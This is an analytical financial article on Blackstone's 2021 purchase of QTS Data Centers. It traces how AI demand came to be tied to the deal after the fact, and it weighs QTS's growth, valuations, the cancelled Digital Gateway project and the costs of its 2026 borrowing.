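In June 2022, ten months after the deal closed, the short seller Jim Chanos told the Financial Times that he was raising money to bet against listed data-centre landlords. He expected cloud computing to keep growing but thought Amazon, Google and Microsoft would take the profits. These companies were the landlords' biggest customers but could also build their own data centres, so the owners of older ones faced powerful competitors. QTS was no longer listed, but the argument applied to it too, since hyperscale customers had supplied about 40% of its revenue.

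Shares in Digital Realty, one of the largest listed data-centre landlords, moved in his favour at first, falling into the spring of 2023, but then recovered as demand for AI computing grew.

Chanos was wrong about how much the big technology companies would rent. In July 2026 the rating agency KBRA (2026) assessed 12 QTS data centres. All were full, and their tenants had signed initial leases of 15 to 20 years. Consultants estimated that every rent in the group was below the market rate, which suggests that rents had risen since the tenants signed. Global Data Center Hub reported in *The Rate Hike Lands Where the Lease and the Loan Disagree* (2026) that Digital Realty was renewing large leases at rents 66.7% higher. Chanos's doubts about older buildings have proved more accurate, judging by the fall in value of some that Blackstone bought with QTS.

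### From cloud storage to an "AI arms race"

Digital Realty publicly linked AI to demand for data centres before Blackstone did. On 16 February 2023 its chief executive, Andrew Power, called the launch of ChatGPT "a seemingly important milestone" and said the industry might be about to see a new decade-long wave of demand, according to S&P Global (2023). David Guarino of the research firm Green Street was less sure. He told Gose (2023) that summer that the landlords might be right about a decade of AI demand, "but it's early innings".

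The earliest clear link Blackstone made between QTS and AI is in a mid-2023 letter to BREIT's shareholders, though executives may have made the connection earlier on an earnings call. CoStar News quoted BREIT as writing that large technology companies were "in the midst of an AI arms race", and reported that it planned to expand in data centres with QTS. BREIT also wrote that it had been watching AI's rapid rise for the past ten months, which dates its interest to about September 2022, a year after the purchase closed and shortly before the release of ChatGPT. BREIT may have thought about AI earlier, but if it had bought QTS for that reason, it could have claimed a much longer interest.

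In July 2023 the Financial Times reported that Blackstone planned to spend $8 billion on new data centres through QTS, much of it from BREIT, according to Bisnow's *Blackstone Aims To Cash In On AI With $8B Data Center Push*. BREIT was selling other property at the time, partly to pay investors who wanted their money back. It had bought roughly $60 billion of property between the start of 2021 and the third quarter of 2022 but had made no large purchases since, The Real Deal noted in *Blackstone's next play* (2023). The steady inflow of cash that had made perpetual funds look like ideal owners in 2021 had therefore stopped within about 18 months, and BREIT kept paying for QTS's construction by selling other assets.

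In late 2023 Gray still named two causes of demand when he announced a venture with Digital Realty that was separate from QTS. InvestmentNews's *Why Blackstone is going deep into data centers with $7B deal* quoted his statement that data centres were enjoying once-in-a-generation growth "driven by cloud adoption and the AI revolution".

Blackstone's praise for QTS then became much stronger. In January 2024, the firm was saying that QTS could become one of its best investments, according to a news feature reposted by the blog climateerinvest (2024). The feature described the purchase as a standard Blackstone property investment, in which the firm finds a kind of building in short supply and buys heavily, and said that the surge in AI demand came after the deal. That July, Schwarzman told investors that the consequences of AI were "as profound as what occurred in 1880", when Thomas Edison patented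 the light bulb, as Oladimeji reported in *Blackstone claims a data center portfolio of $55bn* (2024).

Nadeem Meghji, a senior executive in Blackstone's property business, later called the firm the "biggest owner and developer of what's happening with artificial intelligence" (Bisnow, *Blackstone's Nadeem Meghji Says Firm Still In 'Early Innings'*). He said it had $140 billion of data centres worldwide.

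In these remarks, Gray, Schwarzman and Meghji described what AI had done for data centres since the purchase. They did not say that Blackstone bought QTS because of AI. In August 2025, The Real Deal (2025) went further, writing that BREIT had "jumped into the AI arms race" in 2021 by helping to buy QTS. BREIT had used the phrase "AI arms race" in 2023 to describe what technology companies were doing then. Applying it to 2021 gave the buyers a motive they had not mentioned at the time.

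### How much QTS grew

QTS had 28 data centres when Blackstone bought it. By late 2025 it had more than 70, with over 3 gigawatts of capacity, according to Bisnow's *Blackstone Refinancing 10 QTS Data Centers With $3.5B CMBS Loan*. CRE Daily's *Blackstone's QTS to Refinance Five Data Centers for $870M* gives higher figures of 90 properties and 5 gigawatts. These totals probably include unfinished buildings, which The Real Deal explicitly included in its August 2025 count of more than 75 properties.

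Loan documents are a better guide to how much capacity was finished and earning rent. The 12 data centres that KBRA assessed have a total of 493.5 megawatts, all leased. Ten older ones, which Blackstone mortgaged in 2021, have about 215 megawatts, 94% of it leased by late 2025. Together, the 22 had close to 700 megawatts under lease. This is a minimum, because QTS had other buildings too.

The newer buildings have also made QTS, in effect, much more of a long-term landlord to a few very large companies. The average lease in the older group ran for about 2.6 years in 2021, and that group had more than 690 tenants in late 2025. KBRA's group has 12 leases, with an average of 15.2 years left. Tenants pay about 97% of the operating costs, including electricity.

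Some of this growth supports the 2021 argument about capital. KBRA's 12 include finished data centres in Phoenix, where QTS was leaving its land empty in April 2021. QTS might have built there under its old owners once demand picked up, but it would have had to sell a lot of new shares to build on this scale everywhere.

Zoning, as well as money, limited what QTS could build. The largest project QTS is known to have abandoned was Digital Gateway, a group of data centres that it and another developer, Compass, planned on about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia. At 22 million square feet, it would have had about three times the floor space of all QTS's data centres in 2021. County planners accepted the first application in June 2021, the month Blackstone agreed to buy QTS, and the county board approved the rezonings it needed in December 2023. The Virginia Court of Appeals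 later voided them in a dispute over whether the county had given proper public notice, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026).

QTS appealed to Virginia's Supreme Court, then dropped the appeal in July 2026 (Soisson, *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*, 2026). On 2 July the company confirmed that it had ended the Digital Gateway project (Reuters, *Blackstone's QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia*, 2026). QTS said the state was still a major part of its business and pointed to $5 billion of investment in central Virginia. It had expected Digital Gateway to bring tens of billions of dollars of investment, so the loss was a large setback to its future growth, but it did not affect the buildings already earning rent.

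### Growth and profit

A company that spends heavily on construction becomes more valuable even if the construction earns its owners nothing. Here is a hypothetical example:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchase price | $10 billion |
| Building after the purchase | $20 billion |
| Total cost | $30 billion |
| Later value | $40 billion |
| Gain before financing costs and payouts | $10 billion |

Appraisers value the company at $40 billion, four times its purchase price, but its owners have gained only $10 billion, a third of what they and their lenders put in. If the valuation were 10% lower, at $36 billion, the gain would fall by 40%, to $6 billion.

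The published claims about QTS's value are hard to test in this way. The Real Deal reported that QTS's valuation doubled within two years of the purchase, but did not name the valuer or deduct what the owners had spent on building. Schwarzman's figure of $55 billion and Meghji's of $140 billion cover all of Blackstone's data centres, including ones that never belonged to QTS.

QTS's debts show how large the deduction could be. KBRA's 12 data centres would back up to $7.9 billion of debt if QTS borrowed everything it proposed in July 2026. The older ten back a $3.46 billion mortgage, and QTS subsidiaries sold another $8.5 billion of bonds in April and August 2026 for projects linked to Microsoft. Together, these debts would come to nearly $20 billion, about twice what Blackstone paid for the company. Lenders would have first claim on that amount, whatever QTS's appraised value.

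The older ten offer the best view of how the original purchase has done, because QTS had already built them when Blackstone paid $5.3 billion for them. In late 2025 Blackstone arranged the $3.46 billion mortgage to replace the one it had taken out in 2021. The properties' yearly net cash flow had risen 23%, to $331 million, according to CRE Daily's *Data Centers Power Record $3.46B Blackstone Deal*, which also gave new values for six of the ten:

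| Site | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, Georgia | $1.82 billion | −9.5% |
| Ashburn, Virginia | $779 million | +63% |
| Suwanee, Georgia | $772 million | −14.6% |
| Princeton, New Jersey | $515 million | +218% |
| Fort Worth, Texas | $481 million | +182% |
| Santa Clara, California | $135 million | −12.9% |

These are valuations for a loan, not sale prices, and the earlier figures probably date from the 2021 mortgage. The six sites' total value, calculated from the percentages, rose from about $3.9 billion to $4.5 billion, or 16%, a modest increase for four years that included the start of the AI boom. But borrowing magnified the owners' return. If all ten sites rose by 16%, the owners gained about $850 million, before interest, on the $2.1 billion of their own money in these properties.

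Three of the six buildings lost value, including the most valuable one, and all three are the kind of older building Chanos had warned about. CRE Daily blamed too much supply in some markets and high costs in others.

A sale of other data centres gives a rough check on the value of the older QTS properties. In June 2026 Blackstone agreed to sell its majority stake in three Northern Virginia data centres to Digital Realty for $3.5 billion ($1.2 billion in cash and $2.3 billion in shares), according to Coen's *Blackstone Sells Three NoVA Data Centers to Digital Realty for $3.5B* (2026). They came from the venture Gray had announced in 2023 and were never part of QTS. Walter-Warner's *Blackstone scores $3.5B in sale of NoVa data center stakes* (2026) reports that their initial yearly income was more than 6.5% of the value the deal placed on them. At 6.5%, the ten older QTS properties would be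 worth about $5.1 billion, slightly less than Blackstone paid for them in 2021.

That comparison is crude, because new buildings with long leases differ greatly from old ones with hundreds of tenants, and the two deals may define income differently. But Blackstone paid a price on which the older ten earned only about 5%, when interest rates were far lower. Buyers now want a higher return, and higher rents have had to make up for that. Most of any large profit on QTS must therefore come from what it has built since 2021 for much less than the finished, leased property is worth.

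BREIT's investors see these gains as increases in QTS's appraised value. A higher appraisal raises BREIT's reported return, and the fees Blackstone earns from BREIT, before anyone has offered to buy QTS.

### What lenders charged in 2026

Lenders have less reason than Blackstone to tell an exciting story about QTS. They do not share in the profits if AI demand exceeds expectations, but they can lose money if it falls short. QTS approached them repeatedly in 2026:

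| Month | Debt | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Public bonds for a Microsoft project | $4.6 billion | $12.5 billion of orders; 5.7% interest |
| July | Debt backed by 12 leased data centres | Up to $3.6 billion proposed | Preliminary A+ rating |
| August | Five-year bonds for a Microsoft-linked site in Georgia | $3.9 billion | About $23 billion of orders; 7.228% yield |
| November | Private notes and a bank loan | About $300 million | Cut from about $800 million |

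KBRA's A+ is a strong investment-grade rating, based largely on the tenants, which are all technology companies with investment-grade ratings. The weak point is repayment, because QTS will pay only interest during the life of the debt and must replace each loan with a new one as it falls due. KBRA tested whether rents could pay off the debt gradually instead, assuming higher costs and interest rates and the loss of some tenants. In this test, cash flow averaged $1.16 for every $1 of debt payments during the first leases and $1.34 if tenants extended them. Full repayment depended on those extensions. Some tenants can also leave early, and their exit fees would not cover the debt on their buildings. KBRA said it could lower the rating if new technology reduced the need for data centres.

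The bonds sold in April and August are easier to compare, since both paid for projects linked to Microsoft. In April investors accepted a yield 1.375 percentage points above US Treasury bonds, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). In August QTS had to pay 7.228%, even after orders reached about six times the amount on sale, according to Bloomberg figures cited in 鲍's *科技基建融资代价高昂* (2026), a Chinese report on the sale.

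A general rise in interest rates in 2026 explains only part of the difference. Investment-grade company bonds yielded an average of 5.0% to 5.4% in August, according to another Chinese report, 东方财富网's *投资级评级却开出垃圾债收益？* (2026), so QTS was paying about two percentage points more than a typical investment-grade borrower. Treasury bonds yield less than company bonds, so the gap over Treasuries was even wider, and clearly wider than in April. The new bonds paid about as much as many bonds rated well below investment grade.

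The $23 billion of orders is limited evidence of confidence, because investors often ask for more of a popular bond than they expect to receive, and these bonds offered an unusually high yield. The orders do show that QTS could still raise billions of dollars if it paid a high yield, and the sale grew by about $1 billion from the original plan.

QTS had hoped to raise about $800 million in a private placement, a sale of debt directly to large investors such as life insurers, but in November it refused to offer a higher yield. Some investors thought the yield too low, and others had little room for more QTS debt because the company had borrowed in this market several times, as The Business Times reported in *Blackstone's QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* (2026). Insurers usually hold such debt for years and limit how much they lend to any one company, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮下的冷信号*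 (2026).

QTS cut the borrowing to about $300 million. Only $100 million was the private placement, at 2.45 percentage points above benchmark rates, and the rest was to be a bank loan. Blackstone feared that a higher yield would raise borrowing costs for its other companies.

QTS had wanted the money to repay bank loans that it could leave in place, so it was not short of cash. But it had arranged or proposed about $12 billion of debt between April and August, and by November some of its regular lenders had as much QTS debt as they wanted at the price on offer.
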